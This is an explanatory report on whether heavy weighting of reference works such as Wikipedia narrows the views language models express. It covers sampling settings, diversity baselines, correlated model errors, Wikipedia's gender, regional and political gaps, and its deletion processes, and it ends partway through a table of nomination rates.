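# Whether training on reference works narrows the range of views language models represent

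## What would it mean for training data to narrow a model's range of views?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text from a very large body of text, called its corpus. Web pages make up most of a typical corpus. Reference works, especially Wikipedia, make up a much smaller part but carry more weight in training than their size would suggest. The worry is that this extra weight leaves a model able to express fewer claims and opinions than the rest of its corpus would support.

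### From corpus to answer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers split the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a given stretch of text. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Every passage shifts the model slightly toward similar text, so a source that appears five times has more effect than one that appears once. Developers can use this to upweight a source by showing it to the model more often than its share of the raw text would imply. They also choose which web pages enter the corpus, usually with automatic quality filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition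 of those filters among the places where developers' own values can enter a model.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They fine-tune it on example instructions paired with good answers, then have people rank alternative outputs and adjust the model toward the higher-ranked ones. The raters' tastes shape the result and may well be less varied than the corpus.

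What a user sees also depends on sampling, the step at which the program draws an answer from the model's probabilities. Take a question that Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses as an illustration: what causes inflation? Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model puts 60 percent on monetary policy, 25 percent on supply shocks, 10 percent on government spending and 5 percent on corporate pricing. Two settings, which Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, describe, decide how much of that spread survives:

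- Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. At 1 they stay as they are; at 0.5, monetary policy rises from 60 to about 83 percent.
- Top-p keeps only the smallest set of likeliest options whose probabilities together pass a threshold. At 0.9 the first three options stay in and corporate pricing never appears, although the model had learned it.

(Real systems apply both settings token by token and not to whole answers, but the effect is of the same sort.)

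A model's range of views is therefore a property of the distribution of its answers. A single answer reveals almost nothing about that distribution, so researchers have to ask many times. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which climate solutions models mention. They put 64 paraphrases of one question to each model, 50 times each. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so their measurement left out some of the rarest continuations.

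### Reference works and the four links

A reference work, such as Wikipedia, Britannica or Baidu Baike, condenses many sources into one agreed account per topic. A library might hold forty books on the causes of the First World War, each with its own argument, while an encyclopedia has one article. The article may well mention more schools of thought than any one of the books, but it weights and frames them in only one way, and its editors may leave some out. A training corpus that relies on the article instead of the books has one account of the war's causes when it could have had forty.

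Peterson gives an older example of the same process. Christian communities at times copied canonical texts and neglected or banned others, and later readers assumed the uncopied works had been of little value. The ideas of some authors, such as Basilides, survive only in the writings of people who denounced them.

For reference works to narrow a language model in this way, four things have to be true:

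1. The reference work omits something, or flattens several accounts into one.
2. Its text, or text in its style, gains weight in the corpus.
3. The model's outputs follow that weight.
4. The outputs end up less varied than a fair baseline.

The claim fails if any one of them fails. Wikipedia's editors might drop a minority view, but the model can still learn it if thousands of other web pages describe it in full. Or the encyclopedia might carry great weight in the corpus, but post-training might override most of its influence on the model's opinions. It is easier to make the reverse mistake and conclude from a model's narrow outputs that reference works narrowed them. Raters' preferences and sampling settings can also make outputs narrow.

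### Tilt, narrowing and kinds of variety

People who complain that a model is biased usually mean that it leans. Call that tilt: a shift of its answers toward one side. Narrowing is a fall in the number or evenness of the distinct claims or views it expresses, relative to some stated baseline. Either can occur alone. Imagine 100 answers to the question of whether a country should build more nuclear power stations:

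| View | Baseline | Tilt only | Narrowing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| For | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Undecided | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Against | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Strongly against | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the "tilt only" column, support doubles from 30 to 60, but the answers are exactly as varied as in the baseline because the five shares are the same numbers in a different order. In the "narrowing only" column, two of the five views are missing, but a test for political lean would not detect this because the two sides still balance.

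A lean in views and a loss of range often occur together. Wu and colleagues compared human reviews of 742 books on the site Goodreads with model-written reviews of the same books. The human reviewers' average sentiment per book ranged from zero (hostile) to one (glowing), while the averages for one model, Llama-2-chat, were mostly above 0.85. The model's reviews leaned toward praise and erased the difference between books that readers loved and books that they did not. Peter and colleagues point out that research on whose opinions models reflect has focused mostly on lean and less on the breadth of topics that come up.

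Whether a model's range has narrowed also depends on what is supposed to vary. Wording is the easiest thing to measure but the least relevant to a model's range of views. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 responses compared time to a river. A count of distinct words would treat different phrasings of that comparison as variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that vocabulary-based measures of variety correlated with human annotators' judgments at 0.67, against 0.93 for a language-model judge given the kind of difference the task called for.

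A model's outputs can also vary in the factual claims they make. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, call this epistemic diversity and measure it with Hill-Shannon diversity, roughly the number of equally common claims that would be as varied. Variety of opinion is separate, since two people can accept the same figures on what a reactor costs and still disagree about building one. Training on an encyclopedia that leaves facts out should reduce the variety of claims fairly directly. Its effect on opinions is harder to predict, since someone can read a neutral article and come away with any view.

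### Narrower than what?

A range of views is narrow only in comparison with another. Forty distinct claims about the Berlin Wall might be many or few, depending on whether they are compared with a schoolbook, a web search or a research library.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a study finds that models' answers are alike. "Artificial Hivemind," an influential 2025 paper, judged models' answers to the same prompt to be strikingly similar, partly by comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to unrelated prompts differ anyway, because they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Their median similarity was about 0.11 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, the median was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs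 passed the original paper's threshold for convergence. Models' answers were still more similar than this new baseline, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that differences in the difficulty of exam questions can make independent models agree more often than their overall accuracy would predict. Two independent models that each get 80 percent of questions right should both succeed or both fail on 68 percent of them. If half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each gets 60 percent of the rest, both are still 80 percent accurate, but they match on 76 percent. The extra eight points come from the differences in difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the results of 72 models on about 14,000 questions, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank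 and some of it turned slightly negative. They do not conclude that the models are independent, because their method cannot distinguish a blind spot shared by all the models from a hard question.

Comparisons with humans depend on which people are sampled and how many. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 among repeated answers from one model and 0.657 among answers from different people. This comparison looks unfair, because one person asked the same question repeatedly would also give similar answers. The paper's defence is that most people hear from many humans but consult the same model. That seems right if the concern is what reaches the public, but wrong if the concern is whether models are more uniform than human minds. Answers from different models were still more similar than answers from different people, at 0.750 against 0.657, although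 the human answers were more similar in one language, Basque.

Wright and colleagues compared the range of claims language models express with two baselines. Most newer models express a wider range than earlier models, but all of them express a narrower range than the top pages of an ordinary web search.

Some baselines cannot detect narrowing caused by reference works. Peter and colleagues compare each finished assistant with its own base model, which isolates the effect of post-training. But any effect Wikipedia had during pretraining is present in both models, so the comparison cannot reveal it. Peterson, in an experiment on which philosophers models name, drew his master list partly from the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and notes that it favours Anglo-American and European thought. His experiment cannot detect that models omit a thinker if the encyclopedia omits that thinker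 too.

### Why variety matters, and when it does not

The best-developed reason to care about a narrower range of views comes from the mathematics of pooled judgment. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with one right answer. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

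The reliability of a majority's judgment depends mostly on the voters' independence, which is easy to lose. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if something has influenced them all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence and shared concepts among such common causes. An encyclopedia that everyone consults and a corpus that every developer uses are both common causes.

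The damage has a simple form. If $n$ estimates have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as good as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates, a result that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models that are now superseded (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 real events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula, the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are worth about 2.1. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus and found none, though the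 test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines the useful kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors. Variety alone does not help a crowd, since a model that mixed random falsehoods into its answers would score well on many measures of variety without teaching anyone anything.

Peterson's concern is with what happens over a longer period. He defines knowledge collapse as the "progressive narrowing over time (or over technological representations)" of the information available to people, together with a narrowing in what they believe to be available and worth having. In the formal version knowledge is a probability distribution, and collapse means that its variance shrinks toward zero. Peterson simulated a community whose members could learn from the full distribution or, more cheaply, from an AI source that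 cut off its tails. After nine generations the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when the AI source had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. The simulation assumes that AI cuts off the tails, so it cannot be evidence that real models do. And the definition concerns what people can reach over time, so a model with narrow outputs today is at most one possible cause. (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same phrase for something else, the disappearance of shared knowledge when people stop making the effort to learn.)

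Narrowing can be an improvement, because if models converge on what is true, the variety they lose is error. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task: a model asked for the capital of France should give the same answer every time, while a model asked a question with several defensible answers should cover them. Similarly, a reader may want one agreed account of the boiling point of water. Wu and colleagues found that models' code was less varied than people's but more often correct and efficient. A single request can call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent information about drug interactions and a wide range of treatment options.

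If models agreed only because they had converged on the truth, their wrong answers would vary. Questions with an answer key can test this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models agreed substantially even on questions both got wrong, and that this agreement was higher between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of those wrong options were probably tempting enough to mislead human lawyers too. Questions such as what causes inflation have no answer key, so agreement on them cannot show whether models have found the truth or stopped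 representing other views.

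## What do reference works leave out, and whose accounts do they carry?

About 19 percent of the biographies in English Wikipedia are about women. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2025) reviews earlier studies that found shares of 17 to 23 percent in other large editions, such as the French, Arabic and Russian ones, and 5 to 10 percent among people born in the 17th and 18th centuries.

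Whether Wikipedia leaves women out depends on what it is compared with. Women are about half of everyone who has ever lived, so compared with the population the omission is enormous. But Wikipedia's notability test requires substantial coverage in independent, reliable secondary sources, and for most of history the people who wrote those sources wrote mainly about men, so an encyclopedia that summarised them perfectly would have the same imbalance. The comparison with other written sources matters more for a language model, because the books and newspapers in its training corpus are also mostly about men. Giving Wikipedia extra weight makes the imbalance worse only if Wikipedia omits women more often than the rest of the corpus does.

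### Checking Wikipedia against other lists

Nobody has a complete and unbiased list of people who deserve an encyclopedia article, so researchers use existing lists, which differ from each other. Reagle and Rhue (2011) queried three biographical databases for *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica* and found that the share of women was 15 percent in one, 24.5 percent in another and 28.7 percent in the third.

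For their main test, Reagle and Rhue searched English Wikipedia and the online Britannica for names from six lists, the largest of which was the *Chambers Biographical Dictionary* with 18,495 people. Wikipedia had no article for 13 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men. Britannica had none for 49 percent of the women and 33 percent of the men.

Whether Wikipedia or Britannica had the larger gender gap depends on how the gap is measured. A woman was 2.6 times as likely as a man to be missing from Wikipedia, but only about 1.5 times as likely to be missing from Britannica. In percentage points, the gap was 8 in Wikipedia and 16 in Britannica. In Reagle and Rhue's regression, which works with relative odds, men had a significant advantage in Wikipedia but not in Britannica. Neither gap changed women's share of the biographies much. Women were 12 percent of the names in *Chambers*, 12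 percent of those with a Wikipedia article and 10 percent of those with a Britannica article. In a sample from *American National Biography*, Wikipedia had the lower share: 17 percent of the names were women's, against 14 percent of those in Wikipedia and 19 percent of those in Britannica. In 2010, when Reagle and Rhue collected most of their data, a corpus that used Wikipedia instead of Britannica would have had many more biographies of women, but women's share of all its biographies would have been similar.

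Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, got a different answer. They checked six language editions against three lists of notable people and found that the editions covered women at least as well as men, and that articles about women were slightly longer. But two of the lists depend on Wikipedia. Freebase took some of its data from Wikipedia, and Pantheon includes only people with articles in more than 25 language editions, which makes it a poor test of whom Wikipedia omits. The third list came from a book whose author relied on encyclopedias and similar works, and only 88 of the 4,002 people on it were women. This comparison would probably miss women left out of both Wikipedia and older reference works.

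Wikipedia's own research newsletter has published doubts about the stronger claims of gender bias. In *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, Bayer argues that a raw difference between men and women is weak evidence of bias unless researchers allow for other differences between the two groups, and notes that several studies using outside reference points had unexpected results. Huq and Ciampaglia, however, describe research in which women with articles were, on average, better known than men with articles, judging by search results and the number of language editions that cover them. This would be consistent with editors holding women to a higher standard, perhaps partly through deletion debates, though Huq and Ciampaglia caution that both measures may not match how editors judge notability.

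The evidence on how Wikipedia portrays women is less mixed. Wagner and colleagues trained a classifier to find the words that best distinguish articles about women from articles about men. Words about family and romantic relationships were much more characteristic of articles about women. So were words such as "woman" and "lady", but "man" and "gentleman" did not distinguish articles about men. After adjusting for the number of articles about each gender, they also found that articles about women linked to articles about men more than the reverse. A model could learn these associations from Wikipedia even if it had an article on every woman who deserved one.

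### Countries and languages

Wikipedia content tied to a location is also heavily concentrated on the United States and Western Europe, according to research cited in *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020). A study reviewed in *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) found that Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, typically had four times as many statements about a Western artist as about a non-Western one, and nine times as many about a Western artwork as about a non-Western one. Neither ratio adjusts for how much art historians have published about each group, so the ratios don't show how much of the gap comes from Wikidata's own omissions and how much from its sources.

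Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, trace part of the problem to the sources available to editors, who can cite only published work they can get hold of. In a language with few accessible publications, editors may have to rely on foreign ones and adopt a foreign point of view, so an article in a local language can still give an outsider's account of the place. Wikipedia's language editions also differ in which sources they accept as reliable, and this affects which subjects get articles and which views can appear in them.

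Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, so a developer might hope to make up for the gaps in one by including the others. That works less well than the number suggests. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. About 28 percent of the articles were near-duplicates of others in the same edition, often because a program had filled in a template with the name and population of one town after another. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, and the filter removed 80 percent of them. (The duplicates are short. Across all the editions they made up only about 8 percent of the text.)

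The editions are not fully independent either. Volunteers often start an article by translating an existing one, usually from English. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that bilingual editors consult English Wikipedia to decide what belongs in a smaller edition. Behind this habit is the belief that English Wikipedia contains everything the other editions do, which the paper calls the "English-as-superset" assumption. This belief is common even among researchers who train language models on Wikipedia.

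Samir, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*, tested that assumption fact by fact. Their method, InfoGap, has three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4) splits each paragraph of an article into short factual statements.
2. For each statement, a program looks through the other language's article and picks out the two statements closest in meaning.
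3. GPT-4 judges whether either of them conveys the same information. If neither does, the fact counts as missing.

The results agreed fairly well with human judgments, with F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.90 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Samir and colleagues then trained smaller, cheaper models to imitate GPT-4 and applied them to 2,700 biographies in English, French and Russian. Half were about LGBT people and half about similar people who were not. The table gives the median share of one article's facts that also appeared in the other.

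| Facts in | Also found in | All subjects | Subjects from the non-English country |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article | French article | 35% | 52% |
| French article | English article | 55% | 29% |
| English article | Russian article | 23% | 29% |
| Russian article | English article | 66% | 44% |

English articles had the most unique material, but they still left out much of what articles in other languages contained. In the median biography of a French person, 71 percent of the facts in the French article were missing from the English one. Some of those facts are surely trivial, and InfoGap will have missed some matches. Other omissions are harder to dismiss. The French article on Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who leaked military documents, included a politician's praise for her that the longer English article left out. The Russian article on Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive,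 reported that he had asked employees to donate to Ukraine, which the English article didn't mention although American media had covered it.

Editions can also differ in how favourably they portray the same person. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) found that Russian articles about LGBT people were more negative than articles about comparable people, while English ones were not. Samir and colleagues examined which facts the two editions shared. They found that English biographies included 51 percent of the negative facts in Russian biographies of LGBT people, and 39 percent of those in Russian biographies of other people. They take this as a sign that Russian editors select negative material about LGBT people. The evidence seems thin, because only 1.4 percent of the facts in the Russian biographies were negative, against 7.7 percent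 in the English ones.

### Neutrality and due weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is supposed to stop articles from giving only one side. It requires editors to write "fairly" and "proportionately", as quoted in City Journal. Under the policy's due weight rule, an article should give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view that only a tiny minority holds normally gets no space in the main article, though it can have its own article if enough independent sources discuss it.

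Even when editors follow this rule perfectly, it narrows the range of views a little. In a made-up example, reliable sources on a question divide 70, 20, 6, 2 and 2 percent among five positions, and editors leave out the last two as too marginal. That cuts the number of positions from five to three, but Hill-Shannon diversity falls less sharply, from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally common views to about 2.1, because the omitted positions were rare. The rule also makes no allowance for views that are common among the public but rare in the sources that editors consider reliable.

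The loss of detail is probably larger than the loss of views. A minority position that fills a whole book, with its evidence and its replies to critics, may get two sentences in an encyclopedia. This could be tested by listing every claim in the sources an article cites and counting how many appear in the article. Reagle and Rhue describe an easier test, a 2007 comparison of Wikipedia's articles on seven prominent philosophers with authoritative reference works. On average, Wikipedia covered only 52 percent of the topics those works commonly included. The comparison found no errors, so readers would have had no sign that anything was missing. Wikipedia has grown a lot since then, and seven philosophers are a small sample.

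How well editors follow the rule varies between articles. In *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, Gustafson (2026), who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, responds to co-founder Larry Sanger's attempt to recruit supporters to change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Gustafson argues that the existing rules already allow balanced articles on controversial topics, but that balance takes a lot of research and patience. The most popular articles on politics and philosophy tend to get that work, while less prominent ones often don't.

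Editors can also work hard at neutrality and still disagree about what it requires. In the *Noema* article *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, Wilmot (2026) describes a dispute over the page titled "Gaza genocide". In November 2025 the page described the genocide as a fact. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, said that this fell short of the site's standards. He suggested saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had variously described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, told Wales to argue his case from sources like anyone else.

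The dispute is partly about which sources should determine how much space each view gets. Editors who give most weight to one group of experts may reach a different balance from editors who also consider governments. Wales's wording would give a reader, or a model in training, more views but no indication of how much support each has among people who have studied the question.

### Political slant

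Most research on Wikipedia's politics measures slant. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, as they stood in June 2012. They adapted a method that scores each article's slant using phrases one party uses more than the other, such as "death tax", which Republicans prefer to "estate tax". A negative score means the article leans Democratic, and a positive score means it leans Republican. Greenstein and Zhu define bias as the absolute value of that score. Pairing articles on the same topic let them compare the two encyclopedias without deciding what a neutral article would look like.

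Wikipedia's articles leaned more Democratic than Britannica's and were more biased overall. Much of the difference in bias arose because Wikipedia's articles were longer, and per word the two encyclopedias were about equally biased. Among Wikipedia articles with many revisions, the difference from Britannica was negligible.

In earlier work, Greenstein and Zhu followed about 70,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics over time. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports that the collection drifted toward neutrality mostly because newer articles were less biased than the old ones or leaned the other way, and that revision contributed only slightly. This is compatible with the comparison with Britannica, which is a snapshot and so doesn't establish that editing makes articles neutral. Heavily edited articles may differ from neglected ones in other ways, such as how many people care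 about the topic.

A slant score near zero is also a poor measure of the range of views in an article. An article can score zero by setting out the Republican and Democratic cases at length, each in that party's own language, or by mentioning neither. Greenstein and Zhu cite an example of the first kind, in which opposing camps of editors on gun control never persuaded each other but agreed on how to word each side's position. A model could learn both positions from that article, but it couldn't learn either from an article that leaves them out.

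More recent work measures sentiment instead of phrases. Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured whether English Wikipedia uses each of 1,628 politically charged terms, many of them politicians' names, in a positive, neutral or negative way. Mentions of right-leaning public figures were more negative than mentions of left-leaning ones. Bayer (2024), in a review with the same title, accepted that the report had ample quantitative evidence of a "mild to moderate" lean to the left, and noted that a conservative think tank had published it.

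The Manhattan Institute (2024), a think tank, also reports that some of the same associations appear in OpenAI's language models, and says this suggests that Wikipedia's biases are spreading into AI systems.

Going further than that raises two problems. First, a difference in sentiment is not by itself a breach of neutrality. If reliable sources write more negatively about one group of politicians, the due-weight rule requires Wikipedia to do so too. A critic would have to show either that Wikipedia is more negative than its sources or that editors chose the sources unfairly. Second, newspapers are in the training corpus as well as in Wikipedia's footnotes, so a model could have learned the same associations directly from the newspapers.

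### Captured editions and rival encyclopedias

The neutrality rule depends on editors who disagree with each other, and small editions have fewer such editors. Johnson and Lescak contrast editions such as English and Arabic, whose editors come from many countries, with editions such as Croatian, whose editors mostly share one country and its politics. They add that a diverse community appears to be important for neutrality, and that articles on history and politics can become seriously misleading without neutrality.

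Croatian Wikipedia is the best-known example. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment that concluded that a small group of administrators had controlled the edition for roughly a decade and used their powers to promote nationalist accounts of Croatian history.

Large editions of Wikipedia can be distorted too. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a few editors had distorted English Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland, partly by playing down Polish antisemitism. Editors they named disputed this. Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a volunteer panel that rules on editors' conduct but not on whose history is right, later barred several people from the topic.

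Some of Wikipedia's critics have built their own encyclopedias. *On Altpedias* (2019) examines several that are openly partisan and reject Wikipedia's neutrality rule as a product of liberal consensus politics. The most prominent recent rival is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes it as an attempt to build a parallel system with its own definition of a fact. An AI model writes Grokipedia's articles, and many of the early ones were adapted from Wikipedia's, so a corpus that contained both encyclopedias would have fewer independent accounts than it seemed to.

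Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia of the Chinese search company Baidu, differs from Wikipedia more fundamentally because it is subject to Chinese censorship. Its contributors cannot write freely about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which Chinese Wikipedia covers at length. A developer who gives Baidu Baike extra weight in a Chinese corpus therefore relies more on a source from which the state has already removed some competing accounts of such topics.

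## How does deletion change what a reference work contains?

English Wikipedia's own editors, rather than a government, decide what it may cover, and they delete pages every day. Much of what they remove is vandalism, advertising, hoaxes or duplicates, and losing it harms no one. But deletion can narrow the encyclopedia when editors remove an accurate article because they think its subject doesn't deserve one, especially if they do this to some kinds of subject more than others.

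### The notability test and the routes to deletion

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject needs substantial coverage in independent sources. The guideline gives a book-length history of IBM as an example of coverage that counts toward an article on the company, while a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played in a jazz band at high school is too brief to support an article on the band. The guideline calls Wikipedia a "lagging indicator" because a subject qualifies only after other people have written about it.

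The test applies to the subject, not the article, so an article with no citations should survive if good sources exist somewhere. The guideline encourages editors to search for them before nominating an article for deletion. In practice, the article's defenders have to do much of the searching, because simply asserting that sources exist rarely persuades anyone once a debate has begun.

Wikipedia's deletion policy sets out three main routes:

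- In speedy deletion, an administrator (an editor with extra powers) removes a page without any discussion. This is for obvious cases, such as vandalism or text copied wholesale from a copyrighted source.
- In proposed deletion, an editor tags a page, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within seven days. A single objection stops the process. A stricter version covers biographies of living people that cite no source at all.
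- At Articles for Deletion, editors debate a contested page for at least seven days before an administrator closes the discussion.

Deletion debates usually end with editors keeping the article, deleting it, merging its text into another article, or redirecting its title to one. An administrator weighs the arguments instead of counting votes, and the article stays if there is no consensus. Some subjects never reach a debate, because new contributors can submit drafts for review, and a draft that nobody edits for six months is eligible for speedy deletion.

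The best-known case is that of the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no Wikipedia article when she won a share of the Nobel Prize on 2 October 2018. Someone had posted one in March 2014, but another editor flagged it within six minutes, and an administrator soon deleted it. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that the reason was copyright infringement. People often misattribute the deletion, which involved no assessment of her career.

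Notability became an issue only four years later. A new user wrote a fresh draft in March 2018, and a reviewer rejected it that May because its sources were insufficient. *Strickland incident* (Bradv, 2018) is the reviewer's own account of the decision. He judged the sources in the draft, but notability under the guideline depends on whether suitable sources exist anywhere.

### Who takes part in a debate

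Participants choose which deletion debates to join, so the outcome may depend on who takes part. Huq and Ciampaglia describe research, some of it their own, that divides regular participants into inclusionists, who tend to argue for keeping articles, and deletionists, who tend to argue for deleting them. The mix of the two groups in a debate strongly predicts how it ends.

Deletionists probably sway the results of deletion debates to some extent. But inclusionists may seek out articles they think they can save, so a debate full of inclusionists would tend to end in "keep" even if nobody had changed anyone's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign editors to debates at random, which is hard to do with volunteers.

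People who write articles often don't take part in the debates about deleting them. Geiger found in 2011 that this was true of the vast majority of newcomers who had started an article that was up for deletion.

### Do editors nominate too many biographies of women?

The sociologist Francesca Tripodi (2021) attended 15 edit-a-thons, daylong events at which volunteers add articles about women, and interviewed 33 people. She analysed 22,174 biographies that Wikipedia editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Over that period, women's share of all biographies rose from 16.83 to 18.25 percent, but their share of each month's nominations stayed above 25 percent. Nominated biographies of women were also more likely to be kept than those of men. Tripodi concluded that editors often miscategorise notable women as not notable.

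In a summary of *Ms. Categorized* for Tripodi's research centre, Furl writes that other editors flagged the volunteers' new biographies while the events were still going on, and that saving them took extra unpaid work. In several years, women were the subjects of about one in four nominations for deletion, though editors nominated only a small fraction of all women's biographies. Furl mistakenly writes that editors nominated around one in four biographies of women.

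Bayer objected that Tripodi had not controlled for other differences between the two groups of articles, and compared her argument to a famous mistake about university admissions. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate division and 35 percent of the women. Statisticians found that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. After allowing for this, they found a small bias in women's favour.

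The age of articles could have a similar effect on Wikipedia. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that editors nominate 1 percent of old articles and 10 percent of new ones, and pay no attention to gender:

| | Old articles | New articles | All articles | Nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 900 + 1,000 = 1,900 |
| Women | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 150 + 500 = 650 |
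| Women's share | 14.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25.5% |

Biographies of women make up 16.7 percent of all the biographies and 25.5 percent of those nominated for deletion, close to what Tripodi found. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the biographies of women are new, without any bias.

Women's share of all Wikipedia biographies was rising, partly because of campaigns such as Women in Red, so their share of new biographies must have been higher than their share of old ones. Assuming the total number of biographies grew by 15 percent over the period, women were the subjects of about 28 percent of the additions. If editors had nominated only new biographies for deletion, without regard to gender, women's share of the nominations would have been slightly higher than Tripodi found. Her comparison therefore cannot settle whether editors were biased.

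Articles about women survive deletion nominations more often than articles about men. If nominators held everyone to the same standard, one might expect the two survival rates to be about equal. Bayer replies that this treats the final verdict as neutral. Other researchers have started from the opposite assumption, that a biased Wikipedia would delete articles about women more often. One such study, by Adams, Brückner and Naslund, covered 6,323 debates and found that articles about women academics were no more likely to be deleted than those about men. If both a higher and a lower deletion rate can count as bias against women, neither is strong evidence of it. Articles about women might also survive more often because campaigners defend them or, less obviously, because of the articles' age.

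### Following biographies from their creation

Huq and Ciampaglia accounted for article age directly. They assembled 1,975,779 biographies, of which editors had nominated 84,366 for deletion by November 2023. They then used survival analysis, a method also applied to how long patients live or machines run, to study the time until an article's first nomination.

At each age $t_i$, they count the articles that have reached that age without a nomination, $n_i$, and those that editors nominate at that age, $d_i$. The estimated probability that an article is still free of nominations after age $t$ is

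$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

If editors nominate 20 of 1,000 articles for deletion in their first month and 10 of the remaining 980 in their second, the probability that an article goes two months without being nominated is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. An article that is only a month old when the study ends counts toward the first month only, so it isn't counted as a long-term survivor.

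A second equation, the Cox model, compares groups of articles:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \cdots}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of nomination at age $t$, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline rate that all articles share. $X_1$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the other variables are whether the subject is living, recently dead or historical, and how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared. The coefficient for women was 0.23, so at any given age a woman's biography was about 26 percent more likely to be nominated than a comparable man's ($e^{0.23} \approx 1.26$). The same method would find no difference in the invented example, because it would compare articles of the same age.

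Before adjustment, editors nominated 5.5 percent of women's biographies for deletion and 4.0 percent of men's, so the women's rate was 38 percent higher. Part of that gap arises because editors nominate biographies of living people far more often than those of dead people, and 71 percent of the women were living, compared with 53 percent of the men.

The gap also varies with when the subject lived. The table gives relative rates of nomination from a version of the model that allows for this.

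| Subject | Women | Men | How much higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 2.14 | 1.78 | 20% |
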